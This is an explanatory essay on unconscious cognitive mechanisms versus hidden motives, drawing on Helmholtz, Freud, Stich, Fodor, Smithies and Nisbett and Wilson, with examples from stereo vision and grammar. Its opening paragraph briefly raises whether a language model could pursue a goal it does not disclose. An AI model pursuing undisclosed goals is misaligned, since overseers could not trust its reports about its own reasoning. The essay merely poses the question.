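# Unconscious mechanisms and hidden motives: how the two differ and how to tell them apart

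## Two kinds of hidden mental cause

Much of what shapes a person's perceptions, judgements and actions goes on outside her awareness. Psychologists call such causes unconscious, but they have used the word for two rather different things. Some are processes, such as judging how far away an object is or dividing a sentence into phrases, which nobody can observe in herself. Others are motives, where a person wants something but does not recognise that this affects what she notices or concludes. The two are easy to confuse because either can leave her unable to explain her own behaviour correctly. Telling them apart matters for deciding how far to blame her and what might change her mind. A similar question now arises about language models, because a computation that a model cannot report may look much the same from outside as a goal that it pursues without disclosing.

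A man looking through a stereoscope, which shows each eye a slightly different picture, sees one surface in front of another. If someone asks him why it looks nearer, he can only answer that it does. The cause is retinal disparity, a small difference between where the surface falls on his two retinas, which his visual system uses to work out depth. In a second case, a woman reads a paper by a colleague who is competing with her for a post. She sincerely finds the paper weak and points to its small sample and a loose step in the argument. Yet if she had not wanted the post, she would have thought the same paper rather good.

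The man is unaware of the cause itself. He sees one scene, not two images, and he cannot notice the comparison between them however closely he attends. He can learn about disparity from a textbook, but the surface will look as near as before. The candidate probably knows very well that she wants the post, but she is unaware of the part this wish played in her verdict. (In other cases a person fails to acknowledge the desire as well.) "Unconscious" covers both people because a cause counts as unconscious whenever a person is unaware of it or of its influence, whatever kind of cause it is and whatever keeps the person unaware.

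Introspection means learning about one's own current mental states or processes in a way that is not open to others. Someone who notices that his tooth aches is introspecting, but someone who concludes from his bank statements that he must be fond of restaurants is not, because his accountant could draw the same conclusion. The man at the stereoscope can introspect the look of nearness, and the candidate can introspect the feeling that the paper is poor, but neither can introspect the cause.

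A cause of a judgement is anything that made a difference to it. A motive is something a person wants that draws her towards thoughts or actions that would serve it. Every motive that affects a judgement is therefore a cause, but most causes are not motives. Suppose the candidate was harsh with the paper only because she had slept badly. She might be just as unaware of the effect, but her harshness would serve no aim of hers, and she would have been just as harsh with a friend's paper. A *mechanism* here is a process that produces perceptions, sentences or judgements and is not itself something the person wants or aims at. A *hidden motive*, or tacit motivation, is a goal or desire that guides a person's behaviour or reasoning and that she does not acknowledge even when she answers honestly. A liar who knows his aims but conceals them from everyone else does not have a hidden motive in this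 sense.

### The person and her parts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied a vocabulary for part of this contrast in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he distinguished everyday accounts of what people can do from scientific accounts of "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". At the personal level we ascribe states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to the whole person, as when we say that she recognises a painting, prefers Mexican food or wants the post. At the subpersonal level we ascribe states and operations to some part of her, as when a vision scientist writes that the early visual system judges depth from disparity. The candidate's desire for the post is therefore a personal-level state, while the comparison made by the visual system of the man at the stereoscope is a subpersonal operation.

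Some philosophers think that subpersonal talk of this kind is a mistake. Bennett and Hacker call it the mereological fallacy, which is applying to a part a term that belongs to the whole. Dennett replied in 2007 that parts of the brain do things so much like guessing and deciding that it is reasonable to extend the ordinary words to them. The extended words are useful, but they make mechanisms sound like motives. Neuroscientists write that a neuron "prefers" lines at a certain angle, and cognitive scientists write of the "goals" of the visual system. Whether to take such talk literally is still disputed. On the modest reading, "prefers" means only that the neuron fires more for those lines.

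Hidden motives fit poorly into a division that assigns reasons to the personal level and causes to the subpersonal one. The philosophers of the so-called Pittsburgh School, among them John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby, read Dennett as drawing roughly this division, in which personal explanations concern how rational beings ought to think and act, and subpersonal ones concern how the machinery works. Wanting the post gives the candidate a reason to hope that the paper is weak, but no reason to believe it. Her wish explains her verdict at the personal level without justifying it, and it must also have been a cause of the verdict, or it would explain nothing.

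Whether hidden motives are possible depends on what makes a state the person's own. If awareness were required, they would be impossible by definition, since any influence a person did not notice would belong to one of her parts. There are decent grounds for rejecting that requirement. We credit people with the belief that oranges are not green even if they have never considered the matter, and English speakers reliably say "cute old purple house" rather than "purple old cute house" without any awareness of the rule. The main alternative in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is integration, on which a state belongs to the person when it is suitably bound up with her behaviour. This allows for hidden motives, but it also counts the ordering of adjectives as the person's own, and no one would call that a motive. So although a motive must belong to the person, that requirement alone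 does not separate motives from mechanisms.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a person for this purpose. Some require a rational, reflective agent who can bear responsibility, and so exclude infants, animals and artificial systems. Most cognitive scientists require only an individual system, and would ascribe personality traits to a rat or competence in a language to an AI.

Some cases are hard to classify even in adult humans. In 2006 Jiang and colleagues showed nude pictures to one eye while a rapidly changing display occupied the other. The subjects reported seeing no nudes, yet they seemed to attend more closely to male or female figures in line with their own preferences. They may have perceived the pictures without knowing it, or some subsystem may have shifted their attention much as a reflex would. The preferences were certainly the subjects' own, but it is much less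 clear whether the shift of attention was something they did.

### From unconscious inference to the cognitive unconscious

The idea of unconscious mental causes long predates Sigmund Freud. Kihlstrom (2018), in *The Unconscious*, traces it back to Leibniz, who argued at the start of the eighteenth century that sensory stimuli we are unaware of must influence our conscious thoughts. The decisive figure for the study of mechanisms was the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. His teacher Johannes Müller had explained why we see one image with two eyes by supposing that points on the two retinas are paired from birth. Helmholtz thought that sensations are signs of objects rather than copies of them, and that people learn to interpret these signs through what he called unconscious inferences.

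The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* reproduces one of his examples. If you touch a table with two fingers and feel a grain of sand under each, you suppose that there are two grains. If you press the two fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may deliver the same sensations, but you suppose that there is only one. You reach a different conclusion because you are aware of where your fingers are, and you do so without noticing that you are drawing a conclusion. Helmholtz gave the same sort of account of how the brain resolves the disparity between two retinal images. His rival Ewald Hering held that this ability is inborn and merely matures, and that the adjustments are as automatic as a heartbeat. They disagreed about the roles of learning and inheritance, and neither account involved desire.

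Freud's paper for the Society for Psychical Research, *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis* (1912), begins with ordinary memory. An idea leaves awareness and later returns unchanged, so Freud infers that it must have been latent in between. He then turns to an experiment by the French physician Hippolyte Bernheim, who ordered a hypnotised person to carry out some action at a fixed time after waking, such as half an hour. The person woke, remembered nothing of the hypnosis, and at the set time felt an impulse to do the action and did it without knowing why. Freud argued that the order had been active and unconscious at the same time.

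Freud then separated two sorts of latent idea. Foreconscious ideas (later translators prefer "preconscious") are outside awareness only because they are weak, and they enter it easily once they gain strength. Ideas that are unconscious proper stay out however strong they become, because "living forces" oppose their entry. His evidence for these forces was the repulsion that people must overcome in themselves and the resistance he met in patients. He kept the distinction in his 1915 essay on the unconscious. According to the summary in Bibliomania's *The Unconscious*, merely latent acts differ in no respect from conscious ones, whereas repressed processes would stand in the crudest contrast to them if they ever became conscious. The two senses of "unconscious" are usually called *descriptive* and *dynamic*. The descriptive unconscious includes every mental state outside awareness at a given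 moment, while the dynamic unconscious includes only contents that something actively keeps out of awareness and that still influence behaviour.

The man at the stereoscope fits neither of Freud's two sorts of latent idea. He could not call up the comparison of his retinal images if he tried, and no force is keeping it out of his consciousness. Freud did mention conclusions that people reach without knowing how, but he focused on other matters, and academic psychologists soon lost interest in the whole subject when behaviourism took hold.

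Psychologists returned to the idea of the unconscious on different grounds. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that speakers rely on grammatical structures they cannot introspect, and laboratory work on skills, brain damage, faint stimuli and hypnosis added further cases. Kihlstrom titled a 1987 article "The cognitive unconscious". The term now covers information processing outside awareness, including habits of judgement as well as perception, and its definition makes no reference to conflict or desire. Weinberger and Stoycheva (2020), in *The Unconscious*, give the example of heuristics, the mental shortcuts that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied, which often work but lead people into predictable errors. They stress that these errors arise from the normal structure of human cognition and not from conflict or defence, so a person can be badly and systematically wrong without knowing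 it or having any motive to be wrong.

### Why success with one kind does not confirm the other

The evidence for some kinds of unconscious processing is now very good. Elizabeth Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz gave lists of words to patients with amnesia, who later could not remember studying them. When asked to complete fragments of words, the patients still tended to produce words from the lists. Kihlstrom considers the evidence for automatic processes and for this kind of implicit memory incontrovertible. He is somewhat less sure of perception without awareness, and he considers learning without awareness still controversial.

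We learn little about hidden motives from this. A patient who completes a fragment with "assassin" has been influenced by a word, not by something she wants. Wakefield (2018), in *“Unconscious” as “Mental and Not Conscious”*, also finds a logical gap in Freud's own reasoning. Positing a dynamically unconscious state means claiming both that a mental state exists outside awareness and that some opposing force keeps it there. Even if the first claim is supported, the second needs its own argument.

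The strength of such support depends on how probable unconscious mental states already seemed. Let *U* be the claim that they exist and *D* the claim that some of them are dynamically unconscious. Since *D* cannot be true unless *U* is, the probability of *D* once *U* is established equals P(*D*) divided by P(*U*). Suppose a sceptic initially gives *U* a probability of 50 per cent and *D* one of 10 per cent. Complete proof of *U*, with no other bearing on *D*, should raise her probability for *D* to 20 per cent. Someone who was already 95 per cent sure of *U* should go from 10 per cent to only about 10.5. The successes of cognitive psychology removed the objection to Freud that an unconscious mental state is a contradiction in terms, but they change very little for anyone who never held that objection. The same reasoning applies to more modest hidden motives like the candidate's.

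Bernheim's experiment illustrates the gap. It suggests that a person can act on an order without remembering it, but it gives no evidence that the person wanted to forget. Kihlstrom reports that in later laboratory work, hypnotists have suggested the forgetting themselves and then used a prearranged cue to bring the memories back.

Freud's treatment of slips of the tongue shows what can go wrong when an investigator attributes hidden motives too freely. In one of his favourite cases, the president of a legislature, facing a stormy session, declares it closed when he means to declare it open. Freud treats the wish he attributes to the speaker as temporarily unconscious if the speaker recognises it and permanently unconscious if he rejects it. Wakefield notes that either response is therefore taken to support Freud's interpretation. A claim about a hidden motive needs evidence that could have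 counted against it, and a sincere denial isn't such evidence, because people will deny a hidden motive whether or not they have one.

Kihlstrom concludes that nothing in the research he reviews supports Freud's picture of an unconscious full of primitive sexual and aggressive impulses that people repress to avoid anxiety. But that picture is far more specific than the idea of a hidden motive, and the candidate needs no infantile impulses to misjudge a rival. David McClelland and his associates, for instance, inferred motives for achievement, power, affiliation and intimacy from the stories people tell about pictures, and found that these motives influenced different behaviour from the motives people reported. Kihlstrom writes at one point that the evidence so far shows the two sets of motives to be separable, but in his conclusion he writes that convincing evidence is still to come. In 2018,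 hidden motives were probably still an open hypothesis, with much less support than implicit memory.

Some writers nevertheless expect the two traditions to meet. Weinberger and Stoycheva, who are both researchers and psychotherapists, want to unite the findings on memory, learning, motivation and heuristics in one account drawn from computational neuroscience, and to use it to rebuild psychotherapy. They acknowledge that no unifying paradigm exists yet. Even if they succeed, the distinction between mechanisms and motives will survive. Wishes and depth perception may well depend on the same kind of neural machinery, but we could still ask whether a given cause worked as a goal, steering the person towards what she wanted.

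Whether she can report the cause is a separate question. The table classifies causes by both questions. A cause counts as reportable only if the person can identify it as the cause without learning about it from a textbook or an observer.

| | The cause works as a goal | The cause does not work as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **The subject can report the cause** | A man takes the early train because he wants a seat. | A woman thinks it is raining because she hears drops on the roof. |
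| **The subject cannot report the cause** | A candidate finds her rival's paper weak because she wants the post. | A man sees a surface as nearer because his two retinal images differ. |

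## Processes behind seeing and speaking

The man at the stereoscope sees depth because his two retinal images differ slightly. An ordinary stereoscopic photograph of a street cannot show that this difference is enough on its own, because perspective, shading and overlapping objects also suggest depth, even to someone with one eye shut. In *Binocular Depth Perception of Computer-Generated Patterns* (1960), the vision researcher Béla Julesz used a computer to make pairs of images in which only the difference between them indicated depth.

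### From two flat pictures to depth

To make a random-dot stereogram, a computer colours each cell of a grid black or white at random, copies the grid, moves a patch of the copy a few cells sideways and fills the gap with new random dots. Either picture alone looks like television static, but when a viewer sees one picture with each eye, the patch appears in front of the background or behind it. The philosopher Stephen Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a version by Béla Julesz with 100 cells on each side. Viewers saw no depth when the two grids were identical. When Julesz shifted a patch, it looked nearer or farther depending on whether he had moved it towards the nose or the ear.

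Some simple geometry explains why the shift is informative. Let *I* be the distance between the eyes and *D* the distance to an object. The lines of sight from the two eyes meet at the object at an angle of roughly *I*/*D*, in radians, so long as *D* is much larger than *I*. A second object that lies farther away by a small amount Δ*d* gives a slightly smaller angle, *I*/(*D* + Δ*d*). The disparity δ is the difference between the two angles, which comes to approximately

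δ ≈ *I* × Δ*d* / *D*²

If the eyes are 6.5 cm apart and one object is 1 m away with another 1 cm behind it, the disparity is 6.5 × 1 / 100², or 0.00065 radians. A radian is about 3,438 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), so this is about 2.2 minutes. If the nearer object is 2 m away and the other is still 1 cm behind it, the disparity is a quarter of that.

The same disparity can therefore come from different depths. A disparity of 2.2 minutes of arc corresponds to a depth of 1 cm at a distance of 1 m but 4 cm at 2 m, so the visual system cannot recover depth from disparity without information about distance. Lappin (2014), in *What is binocular disparity?*, reports that people are extremely good at detecting that there is some depth but poor at judging how far apart two objects are in depth, with a typical spread of about 22 per cent. He argues that stereoscopic vision responds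 directly to the shapes of surfaces rather than building them up from the depths of separate points. If he is right, the formula describes the information that reaches the eyes, but not a calculation the brain performs.

The visual system must also match each dot in one picture with the right dot in the other. About half the cells in a row of 100 are black, so a black dot in the left eye's picture has around fifty possible partners in the same row of the right eye's. Julesz thought this matching was the real puzzle, since the trigonometry for calculating depth is easy once the pairs are known. The colour of a single dot is not enough to identify its partner, but a cluster of dots will usually match in only one place.

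Parker, Smith and Krug (2016), in *Neural architectures for stereo vision*, describe how the matching begins in the primary visual cortex, or V1. Some neurons there receive signals from both eyes and respond most strongly when similar features fall on the two retinas with a particular offset. Different neurons respond best to different offsets, so activity across many of them carries information about disparity. Neurons in later areas also carry information about the depth of one thing relative to another. Experimenters have biased monkeys' decisions about depth by passing small electric currents into one of these areas, V5/MT. This is good evidence that activity there helps cause such decisions.

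V1 neurons can respond to a disparity between the two eyes' images without the person seeing depth, so their activity is not enough by itself to make something look near or far. In some stereograms, every bright dot in one eye's picture is dark in the other's. V1 neurons still respond to the disparity in these pictures, though more weakly and with their usual pattern inverted. A few small studies had found that some people sometimes saw reversed depth in them. Hibbard, Scott-Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Depth Perception Not Found in Human Observers*, therefore tested 37 people, who judged whether a disc of dots was nearer or farther than the ring around it. With ordinary dots, all but one did reliably better than chance. When the brightness of the disc's dots was reversed in one eye's picture, only one did, which is no more than chance would produce in a group of that size. The observers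 also had little confidence in their answers.

You can notice disparity by holding up a finger and closing each eye in turn, which makes the finger appear to jump against the wall behind it. You are then comparing two views that you see one after the other, whereas the comparison that makes you see depth happens while both eyes are open, whether or not you want it to.

### A rule that speakers follow and cannot state

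A second example comes from grammar. Knowlton (2023), in *The poverty of the stimulus in the animal kingdom (humans included)*, uses the question "Can eagles that fly eat?" English speakers take this to mean "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" They cannot take it to mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", although that would be an equally sensible question. Most have never noticed this restriction and could not explain it.

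To turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, English speakers take the auxiliary verb ("can", "is" and so on) that follows the whole subject and move it to the front. "Eagles can fly" becomes "Can eagles fly?" A cruder rule, moving the first auxiliary in the sentence, gives the same result here, but the two rules differ when the subject contains a clause of its own. In "Eagles that can fly eat", the subject is "eagles that can fly", and "can" is inside it. The cruder rule would move this "can" to the front, so "Can eagles that fly eat?" would mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?" Speakers reject that meaning, which is evidence that they rely on how words group into phrases and not only on word order.

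To understand the question, a listener has to recognise the words, group "eagles that fly" as the subject, and connect "can" with "eat" even though "fly" is closer. She does this in a moment, with little help from the sound. Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, note that speakers give some cues to phrase boundaries in their pronunciation, but that listeners often fail to use them. The listener is aware only of a question about whether certain birds can eat.

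The blog post *a cute example* (2013) discusses an example Noam Chomsky found that makes the same point without moving any words. In "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", we can only connect "instinctively" with "swim", even though "fly" would better fit what we know about eagles, which fly by instinct and do not swim.

How children acquire such rules is a separate dispute. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky (2011), suggest that reliance on phrase structure may be something the mind itself contributes to language learning. Crain and Nakayama elicited questions from thirty children aged three to five and concluded that children unerringly adopt rules based on structure. But in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) found that children occasionally make the errors that such rules exclude.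 They also point out that simple neural networks can learn to avoid these errors from patterns in the words they receive. Helmholtz and Hering had a similar dispute over depth perception.

Children learn something more general than a list of words or sentences. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Berko asked children for the plurals of nouns she had invented. A child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, but one who gives "gutches" as the plural of the invented noun "gutch" cannot have, and Berko takes this as evidence that the child unconsciously knows a rule.

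It is harder to show that speakers store the particular rule a linguist writes down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares speakers to a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit complicated equations she doesn't need to know. Rules of grammar may likewise only describe speech. The book *Psychosyntax* argues against this using studies of how people understand sentences in real time, without assuming that any of the rules are innate. The philosopher David Balcarras raises another difficulty. If tacitly knowing a grammar only means being in a computational state with a certain function, then a speaker who satisfies the conditions for one grammar will also satisfy them for many others that disagree with it. The judgements about eagles are therefore good evidence that speakers are sensitive to phrase structure, but much weaker evidence for any one way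 of writing the rule. Stich suspects that speakers do not store grammar as a set of linguists' rules, although he assumes they do for the sake of his examples.

### Why the states behind a belief are not beliefs

Whatever form the stored grammar takes, it leads to beliefs. A speaker who has never studied grammar can learn from a few examples to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. When she hears a new sentence, she forms a belief about whether it is grammatical, and she can report this belief but not how she arrived at it. Stich uses the term *subdoxastic*, from the Greek word for belief, for states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He thinks it is intuitively obvious that the states behind our judgments of grammar and depth are not beliefs, and he traces this intuition to two features that beliefs have and these states lack.

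People can normally bring their beliefs to mind, which is one way beliefs differ from the unconscious states involved in seeing and speaking. If a cooperative adult believes her train leaves at six and you ask whether it does, she will normally say yes. Even if she is paralysed or wants to mislead you, the question will normally bring the belief to mind. Nobody can assent to the rules of her grammar in this way or report the disparity between her retinal images.

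Stich calls the other feature inferential integration. Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule *r* belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also come to believe that *r* does belong to it, you will probably conclude that he is. But if your language system merely stores *r*, you may use the rule in every conversation for years without drawing any conclusion about Chomsky.

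The isolation works in the other direction too. You could come to believe that a dot's image is slightly displaced on your left retina because a trustworthy person told you or because you read it off an instrument. The state in your visual system that represents the same displacement comes from the retinal images and does not respond to testimony or instruments. It can lead directly only to a narrow range of beliefs, mostly about how near things look. Stich accepts that such states have some contact with beliefs, but claims that this contact is specialised and limited.

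Stich takes a harder example, which access alone would not explain, from the psychologist Eckhard Hess. Hess showed men two photographs of a young woman that were identical except that he had retouched one to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why, and they generally could not identify any difference between the pictures. Some of them might well have noticed the pupils if asked about them. In that respect the state that registered pupil size resembles an ordinary belief, since we don't think about most of our beliefs until something directs our attention to them.

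Stich nevertheless thinks that the state was not a belief. Asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings to mind something she already believed. On Stich's account, asking one of Hess's subjects about the pupils leads him to form a new belief, perhaps with the help of the earlier state. Stich thinks this because the earlier state was isolated. Suppose the man had noticed that the woman's earlobes were also larger in the retouched photograph. If he had believed that the pupils were larger too, he could have concluded that several of her features were. With only the subdoxastic state, he would probably have drawn no such conclusion. Stich admits that our reluctance to call the state a belief is weakest in this case. The example shows that a person can fail to report a cause simply because nobody has directed her attention to it.

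### Closed by nature or only blocked

The unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis are an apparent exception to Stich's condition of access. He has some doubts about how seriously to take psychoanalytic theory, but he allows for its possibility. His claim is about what a person would report if nothing interfered. A psychoanalyst can be understood as positing a mechanism that interferes with the ordinary route from belief to awareness. Stich therefore adds a further clause to the condition, so that a belief is something its owner would normally be able to report provided that nothing is blocking her access to it. (How such blocking might work, as in repression, is a question for a later section.)

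He then considers whether grammar and disparity might be blocked in the same way. Some unsuspected mechanism might be keeping us from being aware of our own retinal images. Stich accepts that this is conceivable, and he thinks evidence of active blocking might persuade us to call the states beliefs after all. He is much more reluctant to recognise beliefs that are "by nature not open to conscious awareness or reporting". Someone with a blocked belief could report it in the ordinary way if the block were removed, but a state that is closed by nature has no block to remove, so its owner can learn about it only from the kinds of evidence that anyone else could use.

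A person with a blocked belief and a person with a closed state will both fail to report it, and both may be sincere, so an investigator cannot distinguish the two cases by the failed report alone. If she claims that a belief is blocked, she needs evidence of the obstacle, or evidence that access returns when the obstacle is gone. Otherwise, anyone could defend the claim that we have beliefs about our retinas by supposing a block that nobody has found.

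The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested in 1969 that grammar is closer to the blocked case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that a patient in analysis may deny an unconscious motive and later acknowledge it "from the inside", rather than inferring it from his own behaviour. Nagel thought that speakers often have the same experience when they meet an accurate statement of a rule they have followed for years, and that this justifies saying they knew the rule. Stich replied in 1971 that most of the rules linguists propose are too abstract and technical for ordinary speakers to recognise in this way. When speakers do have the experience, it can also be explained differently. Someone who reads the rule about subjects and auxiliaries can quickly try it on a few sentences, and it may strike her as right because it agrees with her judgements about them. She would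 then have tested the rule as a linguist does, without gaining access to the rule itself.

### Knowing better does not help

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor named one direction of the isolation that Stich describes. A process is *informationally encapsulated* to the extent that it cannot draw on what the person otherwise knows or expects. Fodor's standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines are the same length, but the one with fins that open outwards looks longer than the one with ordinary arrowheads. It still looks longer after you have measured both lines and believe they are equal, because your new belief does not affect the process that makes it look that way.

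The sentence "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim" has a similar effect. You know that eagles fly by instinct, but this knowledge does not let you read "instinctively" as modifying "fly". Encapsulation comes in degrees, and researchers dispute how complete it is in early vision and in different parts of language. Encapsulation limits which information can get into a process, whereas lack of access limits what the person can learn about the states inside it. In principle, someone could observe every step of a process in herself and still be unable to influence it with anything she knew.

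People also hold on to flattering opinions despite good evidence, so resistance to knowledge is not enough to identify a mechanism. With the Müller-Lyer lines, anyone who has used the ruler believes the lines are equal, even though they still look unequal. But if the candidate for the post learns that independent experts admire her rival's paper and still thinks it weak, her belief itself has failed to respond to the evidence. Fodor's kind of encapsulation would not explain that, because her belief about the paper can draw on anything else she knows.

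### Beliefs, knowledge and the limits of the mental

Gilbert Harman, in *Thought* (1973), declined to separate subdoxastic states from beliefs. He observed that people work out how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces and texture gradients, and he thought it natural to call this inference. He added that we say computers infer things, so we may as well say the same of perceivers, whom psychologists treat as information processors. On his account, the inference starts from the stimulation of the retina. Harman concluded that there is some reason to say a perceiver believes these stimulations, since she uses them as one uses beliefs in inference.

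Stich accepts that the processes behind perception may turn out to be very similar to ordinary inference, and he thinks only research can decide the matter. But he rejects the assumption that inference can only relate beliefs to one another. If we called every state in the chain a belief, we would need a new word for the states that people can report and freely reason from, because those would still differ from the rest.

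Harman also has trouble saying what the perceiver believes. He cannot say that she believes her retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because he concedes that most perceivers know nothing about their retinas. He suggests instead that the stimulations represent something that may be impossible to put into words. Stich thinks we can say plainly what a subdoxastic state represents, such as a displacement of five seconds of arc, if we don't require the person to believe it. This seems the better view, because it allows perception to involve something like reasoning without implying that everyone who can see has beliefs about optics.

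Chomsky made a similar claim about knowledge, holding that speakers know the grammar of their language and are born knowing the principles common to all human languages. Stich objected in 1971 that someone who knows a fact has usually thought about it, will assert it if asked, and can at least understand a sentence that expresses it. Speakers rarely meet any of these conditions for the rules of their grammar. Martin Davies later listed three ways tacit knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge. The knower has no conscious access to it, it involves concepts she has only tacitly, and it is isolated from the other things she knows.

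Ernest LePore defended linguistic knowledge by pointing to how we explain actions. If Arabella shouts "It's almost midnight!" and Cinderella starts to run, we naturally suppose that Cinderella knows what the sentence means. That seems right, but it supports only the claim that she knows what particular sentences mean, which she can report, and not that she knows the rules by which she understood them. Chomsky later used the invented word "cognize" for speakers' relation to their grammar, so that his claim would not depend on the everyday meaning of "know". Some philosophers still defend the stronger claim that speakers know these rules. *Knowledge of grammar as a propositional attitude*, for example, argues that this claim can survive the objection from isolation. The choice of verb seems to make little difference to explaining how people understand sentences. It matters more when someone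 says that a speaker "really knows" a rule and then treats her as if she could have consulted it.

John Searle drew the boundary elsewhere, arguing in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a state which could not become conscious even in principle is not mental. Mental states represent things under some aspects and not others, so a person who has never heard of hydrogen can want water without wanting H₂O. Searle held that facts about neurons or behaviour alone cannot settle which aspect is involved. He concluded that an unconscious state can have such an aspect only if it can cause a conscious thought that has it. A repressed wish therefore counts as mental, because it could become conscious if the repression lifted. The comparison of retinal images could never become conscious, so Searle considered it merely brain activity that looks as if it follows rules.

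It is unclear what Searle's test allows "in principle". Suppose surgeons could rewire a patient's brain so that she became aware of her own retinal disparities. If this showed that the state had been open to consciousness in principle, Searle's test would exclude very little. If it did not, he would need to explain why lifting a repression counts and rewiring does not. Stich's distinction between blocked and closed states might help, since lifting a repression restores an ordinary route to awareness, while the surgeons would be building a new one. But Stich meant the distinction to separate beliefs from other states that represent things, and it gives no obvious reason to deny that those other states are mental.

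Stich also has a more modest account of representation that does not require consciousness. A state represents something to the degree that it resembles the corresponding belief, such as in its causes or in what can follow from it. The visual system's state resembles a belief about disparity in some of these respects but not others. Searle could answer that this is only a convenient way of describing the brain. Even so, vision scientists can describe how neurons carry information about disparity and so explain why a patch of dots looks near. Their explanation is no worse if we don't call the process mental.

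Declan Smithies accepts that subdoxastic states represent things, but he argues that rationality applies to them differently than to beliefs. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a post on his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, he observes that rationality requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but not with her subdoxastic states. A linguist who denies in print that a rule exists, when her own language system stores it, is wrong but not irrational. Smithies thinks that consciousness explains the difference. On his view, to believe something is to be disposed to judge it consciously when one considers the question, and only states open to conscious judgement in this way are subject to norms of rationality.

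Smithies defends this against Stich's criterion of integration by considering cases that have one of the two features but not the other. Suppose you are disposed to judge that English has rule *r*, and you believe that if it does then Chomsky is mistaken, but you are not disposed to draw the conclusion. That seems irrational, so Smithies counts your state as a belief despite its isolation. Now suppose you are disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken but not to judge that English has *r*. That seems irrational too, because from your point of view nothing supports the conclusion. Smithies infers that the stored rule is not a belief, however well it connects with your other beliefs.

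The second of these cases is less convincing when we replace the rule of grammar with something a person might not want to face. A man may deny to himself that his marriage is over and yet start looking at small flats and working out what he could afford alone. His plans seem to draw on a belief that he would not consciously endorse. Smithies could reply that the man is still disposed to make the judgement but that something prevents him, much as a glass remains fragile when we wrap it in foam. Smithies's account would then need the same allowance for blocking as Stich's.

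Smithies also has a deeper reason for giving consciousness this role. If a state could justify beliefs about the world without justifying any beliefs about itself, a person might have good grounds to think, "It is raining, and I have no justification for believing that it is." He considers this thought absurd. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can guess what is there. A reader, Jonathan Najenson, objected that they seem to gain evidence from unconscious perception once they learn that their guesses are reliable. Smithies replied that their evidence is then their inclination to guess and their record of success, which are facts about themselves, and that the unconscious perception itself provides no justification.

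If Smithies is right, we can criticise the candidate's verdict on her rival's paper in a way that we cannot criticise anything in the early visual system. She can consider the verdict consciously, and she ought to give it up if her reasons are poor, even if she doesn't know what led her to it. When a viewer's visual system matches the wrong dots in a stereogram, a patch may look nearer than it should, but the viewer has not reasoned badly.

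## How people explain causes they did not observe

The man at the stereoscope can say nothing useful about why one surface looks nearer, but the candidate answers at once when asked why her rival's paper is weak. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) noticed a similar contrast in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. A man asked how he remembered his mother's maiden name will usually say that it just came to him, but if you ask why he likes a friend or took a job, he will give reasons fluently. Nisbett and Wilson argued that he often has no better access to the cause in the second case than in the first, and they tried to explain where his reasons come from.

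### From an outcome to a plausible cause

Suppose a woman enjoyed a party and a friend asks her why. She knows she enjoyed it, and she knows facts about the evening, such as who was there and what music the band played. But she did not observe any of these things causing her enjoyment. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, she asks herself, in effect, why people enjoy parties, and concludes that they do when they like the other guests. She may quickly check whether her worst enemies were there. If they weren't, she says she liked the people.

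Nisbett and Wilson call the belief she relies on an *a priori causal theory*, because she could have held it without going to this party. Some causal theories come from explicit rules, as when a driver says he stopped because the light was changing. Others are assumptions that people pick up from their culture, or generalisations from experience, such as a golfer's belief that a bad round always makes him grouchy. A person who has no such theory may choose whatever cause seems to resemble the outcome. Nisbett and Wilson think people usually go wrong by applying a reasonable theory to a case it doesn't fit.

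This account allows people to be right about themselves. If a stranger walks up to you, hits you and leaves, you will say that you dislike him because he hit you, and you will be correct. The blow was hard to miss and is an obvious reason for disliking someone. People should go wrong when the real cause is easy to overlook, or seems too trivial to matter, and a more plausible one is available. They may be equally sincere and equally confident in both cases. Psychologists call a sincere explanation *confabulation* if it is false or ungrounded and the speaker lacks access to the real cause. (Neurologists also use the word for what some patients say when they deny that they are paralysed.)

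### Stockings, detergents and swinging cords

In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by, under the guise of a consumer survey, which pair was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

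The researchers also found a position effect with four different nightgowns, in a study of 378 people. They were not sure why it occurred, but shoppers may habitually hold off on the first things they see, which would favour whatever they look at last. If so, the cause was a habit of judgement rather than a wish to have the stockings on the right.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the shoppers might have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. It is also possible that the last pair looked sheerer to a shopper because she saw it last, and that she chose it because it looked sheerer. If she then says "it looked sheerer", she has correctly reported why she chose it but missed the effect of seeing it last.

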